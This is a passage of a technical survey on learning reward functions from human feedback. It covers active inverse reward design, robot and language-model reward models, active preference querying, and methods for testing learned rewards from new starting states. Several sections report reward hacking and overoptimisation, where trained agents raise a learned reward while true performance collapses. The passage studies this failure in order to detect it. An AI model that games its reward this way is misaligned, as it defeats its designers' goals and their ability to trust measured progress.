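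People may find it hard to say which option is better if the options lead to very different behaviour. A *feature query* gives the person sliders for one or a few reward weights and fixes the rest. The learner greedily selects which weights the person can change, then sets the others to make the answer as informative as possible.

The best fixed values may be deliberately wrong. Suppose Alice can set only the penalty for a red-eye. If the learner fixes the layover penalty at its true value of 5, the agent picks the $7 flight for every setting below 6, so she has no reason to prefer one of those settings over another. If the learner fixes it at 0, the agent switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight once her setting exceeds 2, so her choice shows whether the true red-eye penalty is above or below 2.

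A learner could also show Alice two trajectories instead of reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues argue for asking about rewards because the set of rewards is usually smaller and more structured than the set of trajectories, and because behaviour that is optimal for some reward is easier to understand than random behaviour. A slider also lets her choose among many rewards at once. They didn't compare the two kinds of question in an experiment.

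### What twenty questions achieved

Mindermann and colleagues tested AIRD on two tasks. In the first, the agent picked one of 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the second, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, including "hot" ones to approach and "cold" ones to avoid. The learner asked 20 questions about one training environment. After each answer, the experimenters measured the regret of planning for the posterior average in 100 unseen environments, which had new flights or new positions for the objects and walls.

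Most of the tests used a million candidate rewards. A program that had access to the true reward gave the answers, with random errors at a rate given to the learner.

- **Small sets against the full set.** The full set of rewards, which amounts to ordinary IRD, taught the learner more at first. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret.
- **Choosing the set.** Active choice did much better than random choice, and its advantage grew as less uncertainty remained. The greedy method did as well as a search through 10,000 random sets.
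- **Sliders.** Questions with a single free weight worked well. Choosing both the free weight and the fixed values gave the best results, but choosing only the free weight was nearly as good and took less computation.

In another test, the simulated designer's true reward had hundreds of terms for combinations of features, while the questions still used simple weighted sums. The learner could recover this reward because its inference depends only on the behaviour each option produces. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a simple weighted sum, it became confident but its regret stayed high.

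The fixed training environment is the main obstacle for new starting states, because AIRD's queries can reveal something about T only if the robot can get there from A. Suppose the map included two detours from A. The earlier one crosses T and is worth −5 under H1 and 5 under H2, while the other avoids T, takes 9 steps and is worth 1 under both. A choice between two rewards that send the robot along these detours would distinguish H1 from H2, even though the usual route is better than either detour. The original map has no such detours, so no choice between rewards reveals anything about T. Mindermann and colleagues recognise that AIRD cannot learn the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, and they suggest choosing the environment as well.

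### Choosing where the designer tests her reward

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the learner choose environments but lets the designer write any reward she likes. The task was for a simulated car to merge into the leftmost lane. The environments differed in where the other cars and the obstacles began, so each new environment was in effect a new starting state. After each design, the learner proposed the environment where it expected another design to reveal the most about the true reward. To save computation, it assumed when choosing the environment that the designer would respond with the true reward.

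With simulated designers, these proposed environments reduced regret in held-out environments faster than random environments or the most crowded ones did. Crowding was a poor guide to difficulty. In one proposed environment, the road had only two other cars, but the car's planned path still led to a crash.

He and Dragan then ran the procedure with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The experimenters counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and leaving the road, in environments the experts had not worked on. The learner's proposals led to the fewest violations. Some of the failures that experts rated as most serious, such as narrowly missing another car, broke none of the seven rules, so an automatic search for rule violations would have overlooked them.

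Asking the same question in several environments also helps, at least in simulation. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) found that AIRD in a single 12 × 12 grid came close to optimal after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. When the simulated designer answered each question separately in several grids, the learner identified the reward after 10 to 30 answers. Asking for a single answer that covered all the grids failed, because a reward function that was best in one grid could be worst in another.

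As with chosen demonstrations, the listed environments have to resemble the ones where the agent will later be used. He and Dragan warn that otherwise the agent can still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### One demonstration, several goals

The goals of many tasks are easy to recognise but hard to write as rewards. Suppose a person demonstrates a task by sliding a triangle between a circle and a square. She may want it between the two, close to both, or just close to the square. All these goals fit the demonstration, but they lead to different arrangements when the objects start in other places.

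*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* describes a method called GEM, for Graph-based Equivalence Mappings, that proposes such goals and checks them with the person. It represents a goal by a graph G whose edges E link the pairs of objects that matter. The reward for an arrangement s is the average over those edges:

R(s, G) = (1 / |E|) × Σ r(xᵢ, xⱼ).

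Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the states of the two linked objects, including their positions, and a neural network learns r. Removing an edge means the relation between those two objects doesn't matter.

An *equivalence mapping* rearranges a pair of objects in a way that should not change the reward. GEM uses two such mappings. One rotates an object around the other, which keeps the reward the same if only their distance matters. The other changes the distance but keeps the direction, which keeps the reward the same if the goal is only for one object to be left of the other. When a mapping is right, the learner can generate any number of labelled arrangements from a single one without asking for more labels.

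GEM first fits a reward to the single demonstration with a form of AIRL, using a graph that links every pair. It then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a small change to the goal, by adding or removing an edge, or by switching a mapping on or off for one edge.
2. Retrain the reward to fit this proposal, using the demonstration and earlier answers, varied by the mappings.
3. Find an arrangement that scores high under the new reward and low under the old one, and move the objects there.
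4. Ask the person whether this arrangement is acceptable. If it is, keep the proposal. If not, go back to the old goal and record the arrangement as a bad example.

For instance, if the proposal drops the edge between the circle and the square, GEM might move the square far away and ask whether the result is still acceptable.

The third step matters because GEM adopts a whole rule after a single acceptance. Suppose the person wants the triangle to the left of the circle, and GEM tests the rule that direction doesn't matter. In these tasks "left" allowed a margin of 18 degrees either side, so a random rotation would be acceptable one time in ten, and GEM would then adopt the wrong rule. Looking for a low score under the old reward makes the test more likely to use an arrangement that the old goal rules out. When the experimenters left this out, GEM failed on some tasks.

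### How GEM compared with ReQueST

The GEM experiments used nine tasks in a simple two-dimensional physics simulation. Each task had one demonstration and one test in which the objects started in different places. On eight tasks, a program that knew the goal answered the questions. The reward learned from the demonstration alone never led to the goal in the test. GEM greatly improved that reward and usually found the correct relations. Versions of GEM without graph changes or without mappings succeeded on some tasks but not all eight, and a version that asked random questions could not learn a reward that generalised.

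An adapted version of ReQueST also failed to generalise in this test. It received the same demonstration, a similar graph-based network and the true simulator instead of a learned model. It learned only from the demonstration and the arrangements that the program accepted or rejected, while GEM could also use its mappings to generate more examples from each of these. The result therefore supports GEM's assumptions about space as much as its choice of questions, and these tasks were designed to suit those assumptions.

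Three people then answered 30 questions from each method on the ninth task, where the goal concerned two circles and the direction between them didn't matter. GEM found the right pair and the right mapping, and its reward did significantly better in the test than ReQueST's. Each GEM question took about a minute because the learner had to retrain first, so all 30 took about half an hour. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three people and one task. The tests also scored the arrangement that the learned reward rated highest, without checking whether an agent could produce it.

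GEM is efficient because it has few goals to consider. With three objects there are three possible edges, each with two mappings that can be on or off, which gives 124 goals. With four objects there are 15,624. If all were equally likely, a learner would need at least 14 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. To reduce the number of goals, the paper suggests ignoring pairs of distant objects or using the person's description of the task.

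The candidates may not include the person's real goal. GEM represents only relations between pairs of objects, so it can't directly represent a rule that involves three. It also assumes that absolute position never matters, and shifts all the objects together during training. Someone who wants boxes kept out of a particular corner would first have to represent the corner as an object.

### Whether people can judge the options

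GEM's questions are easy to answer because the person only has to look at one arrangement. However, Liampas points out that people would struggle to judge a reward function from its weights alone, and suggests showing them the trajectories each candidate leads to, with the differences marked. Mindermann and colleagues designed every query so that Alice could answer it by looking at behaviour, but left it to future work to find out how accurately real designers would answer.

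Often one person knows the goal and another chooses the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to pick the reward function that best matched a domain expert's preferences. It tested whether they did better with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score that measures how well a reward function agrees with the expert's ranking of trajectories. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had an expert compare 148 pairs of video clips from a lunar landing game without seeing any reward values, so the expert only had to judge behaviour, not reward weights. Other people then tuned the reward.

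*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses AI models for more of the work. A language model writes candidate reward functions for a racing game, and the system keeps those that agree best with the preferences collected so far and trains an agent on each. A second model, which can interpret video, compares every pair of agents. The person sees only the winner, and her comments on it guide the next set of rewards. This saves her from watching many poor drivers, but she never compares the second-best ones, and AIRD learned Alice's preference about red-eyes from comparisons of that kind.

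## Language models, where the starting state is a prompt

Comparisons are also the standard way to learn a reward for a language model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

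The prompt x is the starting state, and the mix of prompts is the starting-state distribution. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is an action that extends the text, and the response y is the trajectory. Most reward models rely on the Boltzmann model of the person's choices, with β = 1. A developer who fits a reward model on one set of prompts and applies it to another is using it from new starting states.

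### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

Within a single exchange, no response leads from one prompt to another. If a reward model had a separate entry for every text, comparisons on one prompt would give no information about any other, just as demonstrations from A give none about T. Reward models work on new prompts only because they score texts by shared features, and they can learn the wrong ones. Suppose the training prompts all ask for explanations, and the better explanations tend to be longer. A reward model that has learned to favour length will then score an essay above a one-word answer, even when the prompt asks for one word.

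People compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data can't determine how rewards on different prompts relate. As with potential shaping, this ambiguity is harmless when only the starting state changes.

Unlike in learning by demonstration, the person doesn't have to be able to write a good response. A developer can also show a person any prompt immediately, whereas someone has to carry a robot to B.

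The most important difference is that training changes the responses, which can lead to reward hacking even on familiar prompts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) showed this with Atari games, where a new agent trained on a frozen reward model kept earning more learned reward while its real game score collapsed. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) altered the prompts, the responses or both to separate their effects, and measured the reward model's accuracy and how well its confidence matched that accuracy.

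### Overoptimisation on familiar prompts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from the change in responses. They needed too many labels to pay people for, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the person. It labelled comparisons, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the experimenters optimised language models against the second one. When they did this with reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula

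R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained language model and the original. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero when d is e times larger, which is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A developer without a gold reward model can't see when the peak has passed.

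Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the number of comparisons, which active querying tries to reduce.

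### How reward models do on new prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on prompts they were unlikely to have seen. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot. In five of its six subject areas, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best of the leading reward models averaged 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as to answer without the letter u.

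Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but the new prompts may not be the main reason. The original had models choose between two responses per prompt, rather than four. A reward model that picks the better of two responses 90% of the time would pick the correct response over three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent, so the change in format alone could lower its score by 17 points. Most of the new prompts also come from ordinary chatbot use, so they are not a new kind of prompt.

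In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) changed the prompt and kept the responses the same. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each made a different response the right one. For instance, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

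A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so it would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the right response for one prompt in four. The best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of the pairs right, and none picked the right one of the four responses more than 49.27% of the time. The model with the best pairwise score averaged 78.4% on RewardBench 2.

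So even good reward models seem to judge responses partly by qualities that don't depend on the request. However, RMGAP mainly tests requests for a particular style. Zhou and Li didn't compare its prompts with each reward model's training data, so the low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar prompts.

Another experiment in RewardBench 2 is closer to a change of starting state. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 reward models, using prompts from a collection called Tulu. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, but results dropped sharply with a reward model trained only on a different collection, Skywork. The two collections may differ in their responses and labels as well as their prompts, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop. Results dropped even more when the reward model and the language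 model were built on different base models. The benchmark score did not predict either drop, although across 113 reward models it correlated strongly (0.87) with how well they picked the best of 16 responses.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a more severe failure, in which prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers therefore trained the language model only on prompts from the reward model's own dataset, and left out mathematics and competitive programming, where they could check answers automatically. Avoiding unfamiliar prompts keeps training stable, but it doesn't make the reward model any better on them, and users can still send them.

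### Choosing prompts by what the features have not covered

The alternative is to ask people about the unfamiliar prompts. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, let the learner choose both the prompt and the two responses. Their method, APO, describes each prompt and response by a list of features φ(x, y) and takes the reward to be θ · φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ. A comparison therefore depends only on the feature difference between the two responses,

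z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).

Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ to all the answers so far.
2. Compute the matrix H = λI + Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ) zₛzₛᵀ over past questions s. Here pₛ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first response, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number.
3. Score every prompt and pair of responses by b = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).
4. Ask about the prompt and pair with the highest score.

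At the end, the learner averages its estimates of θ from all the rounds and, for each prompt, picks the response that scores highest under that average.

The score is high when z points in a direction that earlier questions didn't cover. Suppose the responses differ in formality and brevity, and the learner has asked 100 questions about pairs that differed by 1 in formality only. If both answers were equally likely each time, each question added 0.25 to the entry for formality. With λ = 1, that entry is now 26 and the entry for brevity is still 1. Another pair of the same kind scores 1/√26, or about 0.2, while a pair that differs by 1 in brevity only scores 1, so the learner asks about brevity next.

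Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Their example has N prompts, each with one better and one worse response. The better response's features minus the worse one's are (1, 0) for every prompt but one. For the odd prompt the difference is (−½, √3/2), so the better response has less of the first feature. Under the true weights, the better response's reward is higher by ln(N − 1) on every prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random questions, there is at least a 98% chance that the learner never draws the odd prompt and the person makes no mistakes. The best fit then puts all the weight on the first feature, and the learner picks the wrong response to the odd prompt, where the true reward is 9.2 lower than for the right one.

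This example has the same structure as the map with two starts, and the odd prompt takes the place of B. The theorem measures the loss at the worst prompt, but the average loss is less than 0.001 if all 10,000 prompts are equally common.

A second theorem gives an upper bound on APO's worst loss that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(κ/T), where T is the number of questions. The factor κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), so it is huge when the person is almost certain to prefer one response. In the example, κ is about N², or 100 million, which makes √(κ/T) about 1,000 after 100 questions. The loss can't exceed 9.2, so a bound of that size is uninformative. The two theorems together therefore don't prove that active choice beats random choice on the same problem with the same number of questions.

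APO itself does well on this example. All prompts start with equal scores, but after one question about an ordinary prompt, the odd one scores highest, so APO asks about it within its first two questions. As with chosen demonstrations, this works only if the pool contains the odd prompt and the features distinguish it from the others.

For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the score by dropping the factor pₛ(1 − pₛ) from the matrix. The simplified score doesn't depend on the answers, so a developer could choose every question before anyone answers one. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of 5,000 comparisons, chosen this way, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On a set of chatbot dialogues, the final language model won 60% of the time against one trained with random questions. They had deliberately filled that training set with close calls, which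 they expected to hurt random choice.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such scores can waste questions on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose the learner estimates one difference in reward at 5, give or take 3, and another at 0.5, give or take 1. The first estimate is less certain, but only the second could have the wrong sign. Their score subtracts the size of the estimate from its margin of error, which gives −2 and 0.5, so the learner asks about the second pair. In an example with 100 independent features, one with a weight of 0.1 and the rest with a weight of 1, their score reduces the number of questions from the order of 10,000 to the order of 200, ignoring logarithmic factors.

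Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair in the pool correctly, even near-ties. Their learner, like Park and Collins's, may therefore use many questions on near-ties that have little effect on the final policy.

### Comparisons with random choice

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. A language model with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair a person would prefer, and the learner queried the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt that asked for a comment to be classified, the predictions varied least on "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and most on "positive" against "Neutral." As with information gain, a pair scores zero if every network gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

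This method matched ordinary RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. However, ordinary RLHF collected all its labels on responses from the original language model, while the new method kept updating the model and collecting labels on its latest responses. The same updating with randomly chosen pairs of responses also did much better than ordinary RLHF, so actively choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The paper's projection of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

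*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs from the responses of 30 language models. The most successful methods chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, not simply uncertain ones. The resulting data matched or beat earlier datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. This seems to contradict Zhao and Jun's preference for close calls, but the study also judged labels by how well they trained a language model, which may learn more from a clear contrast than from a fine distinction.

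*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing response pairs actively rather than at random. The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active choice did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model to the original, and each round took about 20 times as long. Random pairs may be informative enough, Oh and colleagues suggest, because a modern language model already contains so much knowledge and its own responses vary so much.

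Active choice did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in training to avoid harmful responses. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed with active choice, but with random pairs they fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed.

The negative result covers only one selection rule, which first picks the prompts whose responses are hardest to predict. A request for a poem would rank high under that rule even if the learner knew exactly what kind of poem the person likes. The rule shares this flaw with uncertainty sampling, so its failure is weak evidence against scores that measure disagreement about the reward.

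None of these four studies used people to label the new comparisons. Reward models, a sentiment classifier or language models gave the answers. The studies also differ in what the learner could choose and where the experimenters tested the result:

| Study | What the learner chose | Prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Prompts with their response pairs | Held out from the same datasets |
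| Asghari and colleagues | Response pairs only | Held out from the same collection |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Response pairs only | Outside benchmarks |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and response pairs | The training tasks, plus standard benchmarks |

A learner that chooses only between responses can choose which routes from A to ask about, but it can't ask about B unless someone else supplies that prompt. Asghari and colleagues list the choice of prompts as future work. The outside benchmarks contain new kinds of prompt, but none of the learners took those prompts into account when choosing its questions. The experiments therefore don't show whether actively choosing prompts would help a reward model on a kind of prompt missing from its training data.

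## Testing the reward from new starting states and deciding when to stop asking

A learned reward can pass any number of tests that begin where the demonstrations began, as H2 does on the map with two starts when H1 is true. A test for new starting states has four steps:

1. Hold out some starting states that separate features which always occur together in training. Don't ask the person any questions about them.
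2. Freeze the learned reward and train a fresh agent on it from those states.
3. Measure the agent's regret under the true reward. If nobody can write the true reward down, have a person judge the behaviour.
4. Inspect the states where the learned reward is highest, including states the agent never visited.

### Choosing the starts and judging the result

Arora and Doshi suggest holding out some demonstrations as test data. Picking them at random isn't enough, because demonstrations from A all contain the same coincidences. In the lawn example, every cell near A is either both planted and green or neither. The designer should list the feature combinations in the training data, then look for starts whose routes lead through a missing one. B is such a start because its route leads through T, which is planted but not green.

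The new start must also lead to a decision where the possible rewards favor different choices. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who ranks three states as best, middling and worst, and a learned reward that swaps the last two. An agent trained on this reward goes to the best state when it can, but from a new start that puts that state out of reach, it goes to the worst state instead of the middling one.

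Testing a learned reward in a changed environment can be falsely reassuring if the change doesn't force such a decision. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward on an expert's moves in one small grid world and tested it in another. Its outputs in the second grid differed significantly from the true reward, yet agents trained on it earned almost the same true return in both grids as agents trained on the true reward. The experimenters could still describe another environment in which the learned reward would fail completely.

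Regret in raw points is hard to interpret. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) divides it by the regret of an agent that acts at random. At B under H1, the best route earns 6, a random choice earns 2 on average, and the route across T earns −2. The route across T therefore has a regret of 8, twice the random agent's 4, which gives a normalised regret of 200%. A designer should report this figure for each held-out start, since an average can hide a rare but severe failure.

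When a person can only say whether each run was acceptable, 60 acceptable runs out of 60 give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs would fail. But this applies only to the pool of starting states that the runs came from, so 60 acceptable runs from A are no evidence about B.

The last step, inspecting the highest rewards, catches bonuses that shouldn't exist. It would miss the error at T, because under H2 a step into T has a reward of −1, like any other step. The designer should therefore also look at the states on the fresh agent's routes from the held-out starts.

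### Why a low prediction error is not enough

Suppose the learned reward is 10 too high for steps that enter T and exact for all others, and one in every 1,000 labelled test steps enters T. The average error is then 0.01 per step, and the regret from B is 8. If only one step in a million entered T, the average error would fall to 0.00001, but the regret from B would still be 8.

Prediction error does limit regret when the test data cover everything. Say that every possible step makes up at least a share p of the data, and that the average absolute error is ε. Then no single reward can be wrong by more than ε/p. On a map where moves always succeed, a learner can misjudge a route of at most n steps by nε/p, and by choosing between two misjudged routes it can lose at most twice that:

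regret ≤ 2nε / p.

The map has nine possible steps, and its longest route takes four. If the test data contain all nine steps equally often, an average error below 0.014 guarantees a regret below 1. If one step in 1,000 in the data enters T, the same guarantee requires an error below 0.000125. If none enters T, no average error is low enough to guarantee it. So whatever error threshold a designer chooses, a learned reward can meet it on some test set and still produce a large regret. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a similar bound for single choices, which depends on the largest error over the available actions and guarantees nothing where coverage fails.

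Comparisons have the same weakness. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case with two relevant features, one that lowers the true reward by 1 and one that raises it by 0.1. Nearly all the comparisons are between an option with both features and an option with only the harmful one, so they provide information only about the helpful feature. A single comparison is between an option with only the harmful feature and an option with neither, and the person has a 27% chance of answering it wrongly. If that happens, the learner can conclude that the harmful feature is good and pick an option that has it, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than the best option's. Thousands more comparisons of the common kind don't correct this error, and held-out comparisons in the same proportions would rarely reveal it.

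For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those in training. Tien and colleagues found accuracy just as misleading for their simulated robots.

### Rewards that fail a fresh agent

When a learner updates its reward while an agent trains on it, the agent can behave well even though the final reward is bad. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that earlier work had mostly reported the performance of the agent trained alongside the reward. They instead froze the final reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

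In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run. In every run of the experiment, a program that knew the true reward answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. The experimenters varied only how long the original agent trained while the learner collected those answers, up to a total of 8 million steps. They ran reward learning ten times at each setting and trained five new agents on each learned reward. The new agents performed worse when the original agent had trained longer, even though the longer training improved the original agent.

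McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips caused the failures. With 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, and few showed the transition from bad running to good. A new agent runs badly at first, so it spends its early training in states that those clips leave out, even if its episodes begin in the usual place. The study didn't change the starting states, so the failures occurred without any added difficulty from a new start.

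A second task shows the mechanism more directly. An agent on a 20 × 20 grid earns reward for staying in one of two rooms connected by a narrow gap. The original agents seldom left that room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward in the other room. When a single neural network represented the reward, it sometimes assigned a high reward to a place in the other room, and some new agents earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks lowered these mistaken rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have shown which reward was safe to reuse.

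These were small tasks with simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues don't claim that the same remedies work at larger scale. In a third task, a 10 × 10 grid, longer training didn't noticeably harm the new agents.

Gleave and colleagues had found a starker case with AIRL, in the maze where its inventors moved a wall. The agent trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward had a true return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the frozen AIRL reward averaged −27.3 in the original maze. With the wall moved, they averaged −22.7, compared with −6.6 for the true reward. These results are hard to reconcile with the original report that this reward consistently led new agents to the goal, and they suggest that the earlier success depended on details of the training.

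A retraining test also has to run long enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained agents on proxy rewards that its method had corrected. In simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, the new agents were nearly optimal. But the glucose agent got worse when it trained for substantially longer than the agents used during the repair. The paper recommends keeping to the original number of steps. That may be sensible for a designer who controls the training, but it also means the reward is safe only when optimisation is limited. A tester should train agents past the planned number of steps to find out where performance starts to fall.

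### Measures that compare values or rewards directly

Training new agents takes a lot of compute, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. Two measures avoid this training, but both need the true reward, so they are mainly useful in benchmarks.

*Inverse learning error* compares the demonstrator's policy π_E with the optimal policy π̂ for the learned reward:

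ILE = ‖V^{π_E} − V^{π̂}‖,

where both values come from the true reward and the double bars combine the differences over all states into one number. It needs a planner that can find π̂, but no learning by trial and error. Arora and Doshi prefer it to counting the states where the two policies agree, because one wrong action can ruin a task. On the map, a learner that believes H2 picks the right action in seven of the eight cells where the agent can move. The value differs only at B, by 8. Taking the largest difference gives an error of 8, while averaging over the cells gives 1.

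Inverse learning error counts every state as a possible start, so it suits testing a reward from new starting states. However, it covers only one set of dynamics, and the planning needed to compute it becomes infeasible in large environments.

*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, needs no policy at all. It first removes any potential shaping from each reward:

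C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the tester chooses. If someone adds a potential Φ to the reward, each change that Φ makes to the first term cancels against the averages. The distance then depends on the correlation r between the two corrected rewards:

EPIC = √((1 − r) / 2).

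The measure is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards. The tester calculates r over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen mix of steps. This choice determines whether the measure can detect an error.

On the map, the reward depends only on the cell that the agent enters, so the correction merely subtracts a constant. The distance between H1 and H2 is then easy to calculate:

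| Steps in the coverage distribution | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the route from A | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but with one step in 1,000 into T | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| All nine steps on the map, equally often | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The regret from B is 8 in every row.

Gleave and colleagues prove that, for discounts below 1, the regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ × EPIC / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the coverage distribution seldom includes steps that the optimal policies take. If one step in 1,000 enters T and the agent is certain to enter it at some moment, K is at least 1,000. If the distribution omits T, no K works and the bound disappears. Even with good coverage it is loose. For γ = 0.9, K = 9 and a distance of 0.25, it comes to 360 times ‖R‖, so EPIC is better for ranking rewards than for promising a level of performance.

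Experiments in the AIRL maze tested how well the measure ranks reward functions. Gleave and colleagues designed one of these rewards, "Mirage", to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Returns are for new agents, averaged over nine training runs.

| Reward | EPIC, random steps | EPIC, expert steps | EPIC, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, wall moved |
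|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones under all three distributions. But with random or expert steps alone, it rated Mirage better than any learned reward, although agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only the mixture of random and expert steps reached the spot behind the wall. For new starting states, a tester should likewise mix competent and random behaviour from every start in the test.

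Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to drawing S and S′ independently because this produces impossible jumps between states. A learned reward function was never trained on such jumps, so the values it gives them may be meaningless. Gleave and colleagues included them deliberately, since a jump that is impossible in training may become possible under new dynamics. When only the starting states change, impossible jumps stay impossible, so Wulfe and colleagues' objection is stronger.

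*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later family of measures that also use the dynamics. These measures ignore differences caused by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. The paper proves that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. In random MDPs with 32 states, the STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot task, the measure ranked five rewards correctly, but noise raised the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards from 0 to about 0.9.

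The STARC theorems assume that the agent can reach every state, and the paper proposes deleting any state it can't reach. If the tester uses A as the only starting state, this deletes T, and H1 and H2 become identical. The calculation therefore has to use the states where the agent will start once deployed.

Outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and putting more trust in larger clusters of similar rewards. This could reveal where one method wrongly assigns high reward. But methods that all learned from A may agree about T only because they share a bias.

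### When to stop asking

A test can show that a reward is bad, but a learner also needs a rule for ending the questions. With demonstrations only from A, each of these three rules can stop too early on the map:

| Rule | The learner stops when | Why it can stop too early |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on policy loss | A high percentile of the regret is below a threshold | The calculation covers only the training starts, where the regret is 0 |
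| Stable policy | New answers have stopped changing the best action | Further demonstrations from A repeat the same information |
| Satisfied person | She agrees with what the queries show | She sees only the route from A |

Trinh and colleagues built a stopping rule by applying ActiveVaR's value-at-risk bound to normalised regret. Because the learner has only a sample of the posterior, they also allowed for sampling error. With 100 sampled rewards, the 95th-lowest regret is an estimate of the 95th percentile and may be too low. The learner therefore uses the 99th-lowest, which is an upper bound on that percentile with about 96% confidence.

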